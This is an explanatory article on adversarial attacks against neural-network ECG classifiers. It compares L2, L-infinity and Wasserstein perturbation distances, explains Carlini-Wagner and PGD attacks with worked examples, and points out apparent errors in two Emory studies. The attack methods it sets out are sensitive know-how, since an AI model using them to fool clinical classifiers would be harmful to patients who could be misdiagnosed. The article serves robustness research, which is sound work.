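# Adversarial attacks on ECG classifiers: how L2, L-infinity and Wasserstein distances trade success against perceptibility

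## ECG signals, the networks that classify them, and what an attack is

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made with electrodes on the skin. Neural networks can sort ECGs into categories such as normal beat or heart attack. As with image classifiers, an attacker who knows the network can compute a small change to the recording that makes the network mislabel it, even though the trace may still look ordinary to a person. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example.

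Most ECG studies have measured the size of an attack's changes with distances taken from image research. The L2 distance combines the changes at every point of the recording, and the L-infinity distance is the single largest change. The Wasserstein distance, a later candidate, treats the signal as material to be shifted along the time axis. *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (Wessell, 2023), an honours thesis at Emory University, compared the three directly. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) used the same data and the same kinds of network for a Wasserstein attack of a different design. Wessell worked in the same research group, so the two studies are not fully independent.

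### What an ECG records

A normal heartbeat appears on the trace as a small bump (the P wave) as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike (the QRS complex) as the lower chambers activate, and a broader hump (the T wave) as the lower chambers recover. The tip of the spike is the R peak. *Detecting Premature Ventricular Contraction by using Regulated Discriminant Analysis* gives the usual durations as under 80 milliseconds for the P wave, 80 to 120 milliseconds for the QRS complex, and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds from one R peak to the next.

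A digital recorder measures the voltage, in millivolts, at fixed intervals. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings with 360 samples per second and 11 bits of resolution over a 10-millivolt range. The smallest voltage step is therefore about 0.005 millivolts, and a QRS complex covers roughly 29 to 43 samples.

Few classifiers receive these raw voltages. Song and colleagues cut out a window of 188 samples around each R peak, about half a second, and rescaled every beat to run from 0 to 1. The datasets in the two Emory studies instead use z-normalisation, which subtracts each beat's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A change of 0.1 is then a tenth of that beat's standard deviation, which is 0.03 millivolts if the original standard deviation was 0.3 millivolts, but 0.015 millivolts if it was 0.15. Converting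 a distance on normalised data into millivolts therefore requires the scale that normalisation removed.

A single beat also lacks most of what a longer recording contains. A 30-second strip usually holds 25 to 50 beats, so it shows the rhythm, including the irregular spacing typical of atrial fibrillation. A standard clinical ECG has twelve leads, which record the heart simultaneously from different directions. PhysioNet, an online repository of physiological recordings, runs public challenges on ECG classification. Entrants in its 2017 challenge had to detect atrial fibrillation from one lead, and those in its 2020 challenge had to diagnose many more cardiac problems from twelve. A successful attack on one normalised beat changes around a hundred numbers, whereas a 30-second strip at 300 samples per second contains 9,000.

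### Three small datasets

Both Emory studies report results on three datasets of single heartbeats from the UCR archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets described in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018). Each dataset comes with a fixed split into training and test examples. The older datasets, including these three, are already z-normalised.

ECG200 has 100 training and 100 test beats of 96 samples each, and the task is to tell a normal beat from a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The data come from Olszewski's 2001 doctoral thesis, *Generalized Feature Extraction for Structural Pattern Recognition in Time-Series Data*. According to RDocumentation's *ecg200* page, 133 of the 200 beats are normal and 67 are infarctions, so a classifier that always answered "normal" would be right for about two thirds of them. Both Emory papers give a sampling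 rate of 125 samples per second, but the RDocumentation page lists the time between samples as unknown because Olszewski did not specify it.

The ECGFiveDays dataset has 23 training beats and 861 test beats, each 136 samples long. All of them come from one 67-year-old man, and the two classes are the two recording dates. A successful attack on this dataset therefore makes the classifier predict the wrong date rather than a wrong diagnosis.

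ECG5000 is the largest, with 500 training beats, 4,500 test beats and five classes. Both Emory papers give its length as 160 samples, which appears to be wrong. The archive's version has 140, and the plots by Dau and colleagues also end at 140. This may just be a slip in a table that both papers share, but length affects any distance that adds up changes over time, so anyone repeating the experiments should check it.

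The meaning of ECG5000's classes is also doubtful. Wessell writes that they represent the severity of heart failure, and Wang and colleagues call them levels of heart failure. The beats come from PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, which holds 20-hour recordings of 15 people, all with severe heart failure (class 3 or 4 on the four-step New York Heart Association scale). But ECG5000 uses beats from only one patient, and the severity of one person's heart failure could hardly vary across five grades from beat to beat. *ECGAN* (2023), a paper on generating artificial ECGs, lists the contents of ECG5000 as beat types: normal beats, premature atrial beats, premature ventricular beats, and ventricular beats that fall on the preceding T wave.

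*ECGAN* uses ECG5000 only as a baseline, because the data are patient-specific, the patterns are less diverse and the annotation was automatic. PhysioNet notes that nobody corrected the automated detector's annotations by hand, so some of the labels treated as correct may be wrong. A successful attack on ECG5000 makes the network classify a normal beat as premature, for example.

According to Wessell, the makers of ECG5000 cut the recording into beats and interpolated each one to the same length. The time between samples therefore varies slightly from beat to beat, and the processing removes most of the evidence that a premature beat came early.

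### How four networks process a beat

A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Wessell and Wang and colleagues attacked four network designs.

Each unit in the first layer of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) combines all the samples of the beat, with a separate weight for each time step. Wessell's version has three layers of 500 units. If the same beat arrives three samples late, each value is multiplied by a different weight.

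A convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the signal, so it can detect the same local shape wherever it occurs. Wessell's CNN has two convolutional layers, with 6 filters in the first and 12 in the second, each 7 samples wide. Each layer averages neighbouring outputs, and a final layer weights these averages by position.

The fully convolutional network (FCN) drops that last dependence on position. It has three layers with 128, 256 and 128 filters, of widths 8, 5 and 3, and then averages each filter's output over the whole beat. Before the averaging, each output value depends on only 14 neighbouring samples. (Wang and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Fully Connected Networks", which would describe the MLP better.)

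The residual network (ResNet) also uses convolutions, arranged in three blocks. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output. Song and colleagues explain that such shortcuts keep gradients stable and make deeper networks trainable.

Both Emory papers report the same accuracies on unaltered test beats. The first column below is for a much simpler method, which gives each test beat the label of the training beat nearest to it in L2 distance. Dau and colleagues published error rates for this method.

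| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | MLP | CNN | FCN | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECG200 | 0.880 | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| ECG5000 | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| ECGFiveDays | 0.797 | 0.979 | 0.885 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

On ECG200 the CNN does worse than the nearest-neighbour method, so attacks on it target a weak classifier. The MLP's accuracy of 0.916 on that set is probably an average over several runs, since a single run over 100 test beats would give a whole number of hundredths. With so few beats, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the order of the MLP, FCN and ResNet there means little. On ECG5000 all four networks beat the nearest-neighbour method by less than two percentage points. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the archive is at best a poor proxy for solving real problems.

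### What counts as an attack

An attack adds a perturbation δ to a clean beat x, where δ is a list of changes with one entry per sample. The altered beat x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is small but the network mislabels the beat. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and how many inputs one perturbation must work on.

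In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change at each sample of the signal. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Wessell used only white-box attacks, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known, and because an attacker without access can often train a substitute network on the target's outputs and fool the target with an attack built on the substitute.

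A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The two are equivalent on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, which have only two classes, but a targeted attack is harder on ECG5000, which has more. Most ECG attacks compute a new δ for each recording, but a universal attack uses the same δ for all of them.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples that end up with the label the attacker wanted, or with any wrong label if the attack is untargeted. The CNN in the table misclassifies 17% of ECG200 beats without an attack. If the count includes those beats, an untargeted attack has a 17% success rate even when δ is zero. Kroll prefers to compare models by their drop in accuracy, because it subtracts the errors made before the attack.

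### Penalised and bounded attacks

An attacker wants a wrong label and a small change, and the two wishes conflict. One solution is to put both into a single quantity and minimise it. This is the penalised attack, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, who developed it for images:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the chosen distance. The term f measures how far the network is from giving the target label t, and c, the success weight, sets how much that counts against distance. A label changes abruptly, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow, so f uses the logits Z, which change gradually:

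f(x + δ) = max( largest Zᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ ; −κ )

Suppose the logits for a beat are 2.0 for normal and 0.5 for infarction, and the attacker wants "infarction". Then f is 1.5, and the optimiser lowers it by changing the beat. Once the logits reach 1.1 and 1.3, the label has flipped and the difference is −0.2. If the margin κ is 0, f stops at 0, and the optimiser can then improve the result only by shrinking δ. If κ is 1, f keeps falling until "infarction" leads by 1.0. A larger margin therefore produces a more confident error but usually requires a larger change to the beat. Wessell tried margins up to 20 and found little benefit above 2.

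If the weight c is too low, the optimiser keeps δ small and the label never changes. If it is too high, distance has little influence and the perturbation grows larger than the attack needs. Wessell used values from 0.0005 to 20 because the right one varied with the dataset, the network and the distance. The same value of c can therefore have different effects under different distances.

The bounded attack fixes the permitted distance ε in advance and looks for a wrong label inside it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. In the untargeted form that Wang and colleagues used, they are:

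1. Move the beat a short step in the direction that increases the network's error on the true label.
2. If the result lies further than ε from the original beat, bring it back within the limit. This is the projection.

The L-infinity projection clips the change at each sample to between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, changes of 0.25, −0.04 and −0.18 at three samples become 0.1, −0.04 and −0.1. Kroll used this limit throughout, and on the z-normalised ECG sets it means each sample can change by up to a tenth of the beat's standard deviation. Other distances need different projections, and the Wasserstein projection requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

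Repeating a penalised attack on a beat with several values of c estimates the distance at which that beat's label changes. A bounded attack gives the share of beats whose labels change within a set limit. A success rate reported without a limit or a distance is close to meaningless, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole beat with one from another class. Wessell's procedure falls somewhere between the two approaches, because each run applied one value of c to 100 beats and recorded both the success rate and the resulting distances.

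With a perfect optimiser, the success rate at limit ε would equal the share of beats whose smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε, for a given distance measure and goal. Real optimisers miss some solutions, so the distances from a penalised attack are upper estimates of what an attacker needs, and the success rates from a bounded attack are lower estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

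## What the L2 and L-infinity distances measure

Both distances reduce a perturbation δ, with changes δ₁ to δₙ at the n samples of a beat, to one number:

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

For changes of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 at three samples, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. Both are Lp distances, where Lp is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the distance approaches L-infinity, which is the largest absolute change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

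Wessell's printed formula for the L-infinity distance omits the absolute-value signs, so read literally it would give 0.3 for the changes above. Beside the formula, Wessell describes the distance as the largest difference at any time step, so the omission is probably a notation error.

The square of the largest change is one of the n terms in the L2 sum, and no other term exceeds it. It follows that

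L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √n · L∞

An ECG200 beat has 96 samples, so changing every sample by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 0.1 × √96, or about 0.98, the same as a single spike of 0.98. The L-infinity distance is 0.1 for the change at every sample and 0.98 for the spike. An L2 limit lets the attacker choose between a slight change everywhere and one tall spike. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 rules out the spike but doesn't restrict how many samples change.

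The L2 distance also depends on the length of the recording. A change of 0.1 at every sample gives an L2 distance of 1.17 on ECGFiveDays, where each recording has 136 samples, and 9.49 on a strip of 9,000 samples. Anyone who reuses an L2 limit on another dataset has to adjust it for length.

The left-hand inequality, which says that the L-infinity distance cannot exceed the L2 distance, helps check published numbers. For the L2 attack on the ECG200 CNN, Wessell reports an average L2 distance of 0.012 and an average Fréchet distance of 0.214. The Fréchet distance is the largest gap between two curves when we move along both in the way that keeps that gap smallest. Comparing the curves sample by sample is one way to move along them, so the Fréchet distance cannot exceed the L-infinity distance, and therefore cannot exceed the L2 distance. Since the reported Fréchet distance is about 18 times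 the reported L2 distance, the column headed L2 more likely contains a mean of squared changes.

### The best single step

Suppose the attacker may take only one step. For a small δ, the network's error on the true label rises by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where g is the gradient. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible within the limit ε.

Under L-infinity each sample has its own allowance, so using it at one sample takes nothing from the others. The best choice is to move every sample by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

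δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

The error then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

Under L2 all the samples share one allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the sum at no more than the L2 length of δ times the L2 length of g, and it reaches that value only when δ is a positive multiple of g. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 length of the gradient.

If the gradient of the error over four samples is (4, −2, 2, 1), its L2 length is 5. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the best step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the error by 0.9 and has an L2 distance of 0.2. The best step within that L2 distance is (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, 0.04), which raises the error by 1.0. The last sample, where the network is least sensitive, moves as far as the first under the L-infinity limit but only a quarter as far under the L2 limit.

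Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the first of these steps for image classifiers and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, described L2 and L1 versions alongside it. To compare the distances fairly, they set each limit to the size of a change of ε in every one of the n input values, which makes the L2 limit √n · ε. They attacked networks that play Atari games. In Pong, the L-infinity step vanished when they rounded the picture to 8-bit values, yet it still made the network miss the ball. The L1 step, which concentrates the change in a few pixels, created a fake ball below the real one.

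Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign step to explain why such small changes work. If the input has n samples and the average absolute gradient is m, the error rises by about εmn. Each sample changes by at most ε however long the input is, but the combined effect grows with n. With ε = 0.1, the error rises by about 9.6m for a 96-sample beat and 900m for a 9,000-sample strip, assuming m is the same for both. In a network that averages over the whole recording, as the FCN does, m is smaller for longer recordings, which offsets the growth.

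### Square waves and local peaks

A sign step changes each sample by +ε or −ε, except in the rare case where the gradient is exactly zero. Plotted as a line, the perturbation is therefore a square wave. It stays flat while the gradient keeps its sign and jumps by 2ε from one sample to the next when the sign changes, even if the gradient passes smoothly through zero.

PGD under an L-infinity limit repeats the sign step with a smaller step size and clips the result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended with very similar errors. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the usual choice under this limit, and *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*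 describes it as the most common algorithm.

Repeating the step could soften the square wave, because a sample whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up somewhere between the limits, but the settings used on ECGs allow little of this. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network trained on single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, using 20 steps of size 1 and a limit of 10. A sample whose gradient keeps its sign reaches that limit after ten steps and stays there for the other ten. The resulting traces had square-wave artefacts that Han and colleagues call physiologically implausible, and clinicians usually picked out these traces.

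Under L2, the perturbation takes the shape of the gradient. It is largest where the network is most sensitive and close to zero where the network hardly responds, so if a classifier relies on a few features of the beat, the perturbation has a few local peaks. The L2 distance doesn't smooth these peaks, so a jagged gradient produces a jagged perturbation.

Wessell plotted attacks on one ECG200 beat at equal success rates. The L-infinity perturbation was the most visible, and the L2 version stayed closest to the original. Wessell warns against reading much into a single beat. These were penalised attacks, which take no sign steps, so the square-wave argument cannot explain the difference. A more likely cause is how a penalised attack has to handle the L-infinity distance.

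### Penalising the largest change

Penalised attacks usually use gradient descent. This works well with the squared L2 distance because the penalty pulls every sample back towards its original value, in proportion to how far it has moved.

The L-infinity distance depends only on the sample with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that gradient descent gets stuck oscillating when this distance is used as a penalty. Suppose two samples have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces only the first, while the misclassification term may increase the second. After a step the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51. The penalty now reduces only the second, and the next step can make the first change the largest again.

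Their solution was to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ at 0.45, the penalty pushes both samples in the example down together. The attack starts with τ = 1 and solves the problem. If every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and solves again, starting from the previous solution. It stops when some change stays at or above τ. τ falls below 0.1 after 22 reductions, and the last two thresholds tried differ by 10%, which limits how precisely the method can locate the smallest L-infinity distance. Carlini and Wagner began with a very low c and doubled it after each failure.

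Wessell used the same method, including the factor of 0.9. Both works print the penalty without absolute-value signs. Taken literally, this would let a sample decrease by any amount without penalty. Limiting the largest absolute change requires the absolute-value form given above.

When τ is 0.1, a change of 0.09 adds nothing to the threshold penalty, so the optimiser can leave it in place even if it does not help to change the label. Wessell's algorithm starts from random noise. An L2 penalty shrinks that noise at every sample, but the threshold penalty leaves any noise below τ. This may be why the L-infinity perturbation in Wessell's plot was the most visible.

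### From pixels to heartbeats

Both distances came to ECG research from work on images, where L-infinity had a specific justification. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. Their best-known example used ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest stored step. (They also used 0.25 on handwritten digits, on the grounds that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the result.)

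In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied the sign step to time series by adapting an image-attack library. They ran FGSM and an iterated version that works like PGD against a ResNet on 85 datasets from the UCR archive. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterated attack by 56.89%. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool. ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 samples per series, was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks. This fits the formula εmn, though the datasets differ in many ways besides length.

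They set ε to 0.1, following the image papers. On an image scaled from 0 to 1, that is a tenth of the range from black to white. On a heartbeat with a standard deviation of 0.3 millivolts before z-normalisation, it is 0.03 millivolts, or about six of the smallest voltage steps of the recorder that Song and colleagues describe. The argument from storage precision does not apply to a change that large.

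The same change in values can also be easier to see on a line plot than in an image. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) took an array of values between −1 and 1, changed a few of them by 0.1, and drew both versions as grey-scale images and as line curves. The changes stood out far more on the curves. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and Devanne, 2023) likewise concludes that attacks people can't see on images are easy to see on time series. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the fact that FGSM changes the whole series, reasoning that people notice a global change more easily than a local one.

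Image researchers acknowledged the limits of these distances. Carlini and Wagner wrote that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a good metric to future work. Mądry and colleagues also called for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity.

### Order and timing

Shuffling the entries of δ changes neither distance, because sums and maximums don't depend on order. The table gives both distances for five perturbations of a 96-sample beat.

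| Perturbation | Appearance on the trace | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 at every sample | Whole trace slightly higher | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| +0.1 for 48 samples, then −0.1 for 48 | One step down in the middle | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 at alternate samples | Fine sawtooth | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 at one sample | Narrow spike | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| QRS complex one sample late | Almost no visible change | 1.90 | 0.6 |

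The second and third perturbations contain the same 96 numbers in a different order, but one is a single step and the other, the sawtooth, roughens the entire beat. The first perturbation has the same L2 and L-infinity distances as the sawtooth, even though it leaves the shape of the beat unchanged and a classifier that normalises its input would remove it completely.

The last row uses a simplified QRS complex, a triangle that rises from 0 to 3 standard deviations over five sampling intervals and falls back over the next five. At 125 samples per second, it lasts 80 milliseconds. A delay of one sample lowers each of the five rising values by 0.6 and raises each of the five falling values by 0.6. The L2 distance is 0.6 × √10, or 1.90, nearly twice that of the sawtooth. The L-infinity distance is 0.6, six times the limit of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. But the delay is only 8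 milliseconds, or 0.2 millimetres on ECG paper running at the standard 25 millimetres per second. A delay of two samples increases the L2 distance to 3.50 and the L-infinity distance to 1.2.

This happens because both distances compare each sample only with the sample at the same position, and neighbouring samples on a steep slope have very different values. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) makes the same objection to L2 for time series in general. In the paper's experiments, small perturbations produced adversarial examples that were further from the original in L2 distance than series from two different classes were from each other.

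An attack limited to a small L2 or L-infinity distance can therefore roughen a beat but cannot move its QRS complex by even one sample. The attack's success rate does not show whether the network would also misread a beat after a slight change in timing, which a person would be less likely to notice.

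## What the Wasserstein distance measures on an ECG

Under the L2 and L-infinity distances, delaying a QRS complex by one sample counts as a large change. The Wasserstein distance measures how much of a signal has moved and how far, so it grows in proportion to the length of the delay. Researchers also call it the earth mover's distance. If each sample is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row of piles into another. Moving one unit of earth by one sample takes 1 unit of work, and moving it by two samples takes 2.

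### The cheapest way to move a pile

Let u and v be the two rows, and let mᵢₖ be the amount that goes from position i to position k. Then

W(u, v) = minimum of Σ mᵢₖ · |i − k|

over all plans that use up everything in u and produce exactly v. (This is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Other versions raise |i − k| to a higher power, but the ECG attacks use this one.)

Suppose u is (2, 1, 0) and v is (1, 1, 1). We can turn u into v by moving one unit from the first position to the third, a total movement of 2. We can also move one unit from the first position to the second and another from the second to the third, which is also a total movement of 2. No plan requires less movement, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.

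For a 96-sample beat a plan has 96 × 96 = 9,216 entries, and finding the best one generally requires an optimiser. Along a single axis there is a shortcut. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a long mathematical introduction to the subject, gives the closed form

W(u, v) = ∫ |F_u(t) − F_v(t)| dt

where F_u(t) is the total amount of u at or before position t.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, explain the discrete version as a flow between neighbouring samples. If the first i samples of u hold more in total than the first i samples of v, the excess has to move right across the gap between samples i and i + 1, and if they hold less, the shortfall has to come from the right. Each unit that crosses a gap adds 1 to the distance, so the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative totals at every gap. In the example, the cumulative totals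 are (2, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3), which differ by 1, 1 and 0, again giving 2.

In an attack, u is the clean beat x and v is the altered beat x + δ. The values of x cancel when we subtract one cumulative total from the other, and only the perturbation remains:

W = |δ₁| + |δ₁ + δ₂| + … + |δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ| = Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ δⱼ|

This is the running-sum Wasserstein distance, the L1 distance applied to the running sum of δ. Both Emory papers give this formula, but Wang and colleagues print it with a wrong index inside the sums.

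### Why an ECG does not fit the definition

The Wasserstein distance requires both signals to be non-negative and to have the same total. A z-normalised beat has many negative values, and an altered beat may not have the same total as the clean one. *Seismic Inversion and the Data Normalization for Optimal Transport* (2018) calls these two requirements a crucial limitation for general signals.

The negative values are harmless here. *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) points out that the Wasserstein-1 distance stays the same when both signals gain or lose the same mass. We could therefore raise both beats by the same amount until every value is positive, without changing the distance between them.

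The values of a z-normalised beat sum to zero, so those of the altered beat sum to the total of the entries of δ. If that total isn't zero, some earth is left over or missing, and no plan can turn one beat into the other. Wessell concedes in a footnote that the distance is technically undefined for vectors with different sums, but defends its use by saying that it has worked well elsewhere in machine learning.

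The running-sum formula still returns a number in this case. It equals the transport cost of moving the surplus to an imaginary extra position just after the end of the beat, or of bringing the shortfall from there. A single change of 0.98 therefore gives 96 × 0.98, or about 94, at the first sample and 0.98 at the last. Summing the beat from right to left would swap these two values, whereas a true transport cost is the same in both directions.

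Researchers in other fields have found ways to use transport to compare signals with negative values. Fabiani, Schlecht and Elvander (2026), in *Signed Wasserstein Distance for Room Impulse Response Comparison*, compare recordings of how a room echoes. They group the positive part of each signal with the negative part of the other, which gives two non-negative rows, and rescale the rows if their totals differ. Thorpe, Park and colleagues (2016), in *A Transportation L^p Distance for Signal Analysis*, propose a different distance that combines transport with a comparison of signal intensities and can be applied directly to signed signals.

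For an ECG attack, the simplest remedy would be to require that the changes sum to zero. The running-sum distance then equals the least work needed to move the positive changes in δ onto the negative ones. *Fast Optimal Transport Averaging of Neuroimaging Data* (2015) describes this construction, which goes back to the mathematician Kantorovich. Neither Emory paper describes a zero-sum condition.

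### Four perturbations with the same L2 distance

The perturbations below all apply to a 96-sample beat, and all have an L2 distance of about 0.98.

| Perturbation | Running sum | L-infinity | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 and −0.1 at alternate samples | Alternates between 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| +0.1 at every sample | Climbs steadily from 0.1 to 9.6 | 0.1 | 465.6 |
| 0.98 at sample 48 only | 0, then 0.98 for the last 49 samples | 0.98 | 48 |
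| +0.69 and −0.69 at two neighbouring samples | 0.69 once, otherwise 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The zigzag's running sum returns to zero at every second sample, so only 48 terms of 0.1 remain. With a constant offset, the running sum grows at every sample, and its terms add up to 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 96). The lone spike is never cancelled, so it stays in the running sum for every remaining sample. In the neighbouring pair, the second change cancels the first immediately.

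The constant offset therefore has a Wasserstein distance nearly 700 times as large as the pair's, even though the offset leaves the beat's shape unchanged and the pair puts a jump of 1.38 standard deviations between two adjacent samples.

The offset's Wasserstein distance also depends heavily on recording length. It grows roughly with the square of the number of samples, whereas the L2 distance grows with the square root. The same 0.1 offset has a Wasserstein distance of 931.6 on a 136-sample ECGFiveDays beat and about 4 million on a 9,000-sample strip.

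The main attraction of the Wasserstein distance is that it increases the further a feature moves, as when a QRS complex is delayed. The triangle from the previous section rises to 3 standard deviations and falls back over ten sampling intervals, so its values add up to 15. Delaying it by one sample gives a Wasserstein distance of 15, and delaying it by two gives 30. Once the delayed triangle no longer overlaps the original, the L2 distance stays at 7.8 however much further the triangle moves.

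The running-sum distance is large for changes that keep the same sign over many samples and small for sharp changes that cancel at once, so a small delay can have a larger distance than a jagged change. A limit of 15 is just wide enough to allow a one-sample delay, but it would also allow changes of +15 and −15 to two neighbouring samples, each five times the height of the QRS complex. A limit of 5 would allow the whole zigzag but rule out the delay.

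*The quadratic Wasserstein metric for inverse data matching* (Engquist, Ren and Yang, 2019) proves a similar result for the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares the distance moved. When two signals are close, this distance behaves like a norm that gives less weight to higher-frequency components. The paper studies the reconstruction of unknown quantities from noisy measurements, where this weighting reduces the effect of fast noise but also blurs the result. For an attacker, the same weighting means that fast changes use up little of the distance limit.

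Fabiani and colleagues found a related trade-off between timing and size. When they used their signed Wasserstein distance to recover the dimensions of a simulated room, which determine when echoes arrive, the average error was 0.42 metres, compared with 2.58 metres for a squared-error measure. When they recovered how much sound the walls absorb, which affects the height of the echoes, the Wasserstein distance gave the largest error of the four measures they tried.

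Favouring fast changes is not necessarily a fault in an attack. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* confines its perturbations to high frequencies, on the grounds that slow components are easier to see. That argument works better for many tiny fast changes, such as the zigzag, than for one tall spike. An attacker who considers only the Wasserstein distance has no reason to prefer the zigzag, because a zigzag of ±0.1 over the whole beat and a single neighbouring pair of +4.8 and −4.8 both have a Wasserstein distance of 4.8.

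### Two distances with the same name

So far we have treated each voltage as an amount of mass located at a point in time. We can also treat each sample as an equal unit of mass located at its voltage, which gives quite different results. The Wasserstein distance then compares how often each voltage occurs in the two beats and ignores when it occurs. To compute it for two beats of equal length, we sort the voltages in each beat and average the absolute differences between the two sorted lists.

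Under this version, playing a beat backwards gives a distance of zero, because the set of voltages stays the same. Delaying the triangular QRS complex along a flat baseline also gives a distance of zero, while adding a constant offset of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Given two lists of numbers, the wasserstein_distance function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, computes the version based on values. In an example from its documentation, the distance between the lists 0, 1, 3 and 5, 6, 8 is 5.0, because every value has moved by 5. A user can supply time points as the values and voltages as their weights, but this fails for a z-normalised beat, because the weights must have a positive sum and the beat's voltages sum to zero.

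A figure in Wessell's thesis suggests that a mix-up of this kind may have occurred. It shows two visually similar curves, and its caption gives their L1 distance as 24.0, their L2 distance as 2.45 and their Wasserstein distance as 0.25. The L1 distance between two series of 96 samples is at most √96 times their L2 distance, and reaches that limit only if every sample differs by the same amount. Here the ratio is 9.80, which is √96 to the precision given. If the curves are ECG200 beats, which have 96 samples, every sample must therefore have moved by 24.0/96 = 0.25, the same value as the reported Wasserstein distance.

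The printed running-sum formula cannot give 0.25 for such a pair. Each change δᵢ is the difference between two successive running sums, so its size is at most the sum of their sizes. Adding this up over the beat gives

W ≥ L1 / 2

and the Wasserstein distance must be at least 12. It equals 12 when the changes alternate in sign. If all the changes have the same sign, it is 1,164.

The version based on values, however, gives exactly 0.25 for a curve shifted up or down by 0.25. The most likely explanation is that the figure shows one beat at two heights and the caption reports the distance between their voltage distributions. This inference rests on three numbers, and a running sum divided by some large constant could also produce 0.25.

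The thesis's results raise the same doubt. For the Wasserstein attack on the ECG200 CNN, Wessell reports an average L1 distance of 0.197 and an average Wasserstein distance of 0.006, but the formula requires a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.0985. Dividing both distances by the number of samples doesn't remove the discrepancy, because the minimum shrinks by the same factor. The voltage-based version can never exceed the average absolute change per sample. If the L1 column contains that average, all 32 pairs of figures for ECG200 satisfy this condition, which is consistent with Wessell having used the voltage-based version but doesn't prove it.

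Wang and colleagues also report figures that conflict with the printed formula. Their adversarial examples with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 had L-infinity distances of up to 0.2. Under the formula, the L-infinity distance can never exceed the Wasserstein distance, because the change to any one sample is at most the sum of two of the terms that the formula adds up. Dividing the running-sum total by the number of samples would be enough to reconcile these two figures, but not Wessell's.

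Minimising the printed formula favours changes that cancel quickly, while minimising the version based on values lets an attack exchange voltages between distant parts of the beat with little increase in the distance. The code therefore needs checking before the two papers' Wasserstein distances are compared with each other or with the worked examples above.

### Wasserstein PGD

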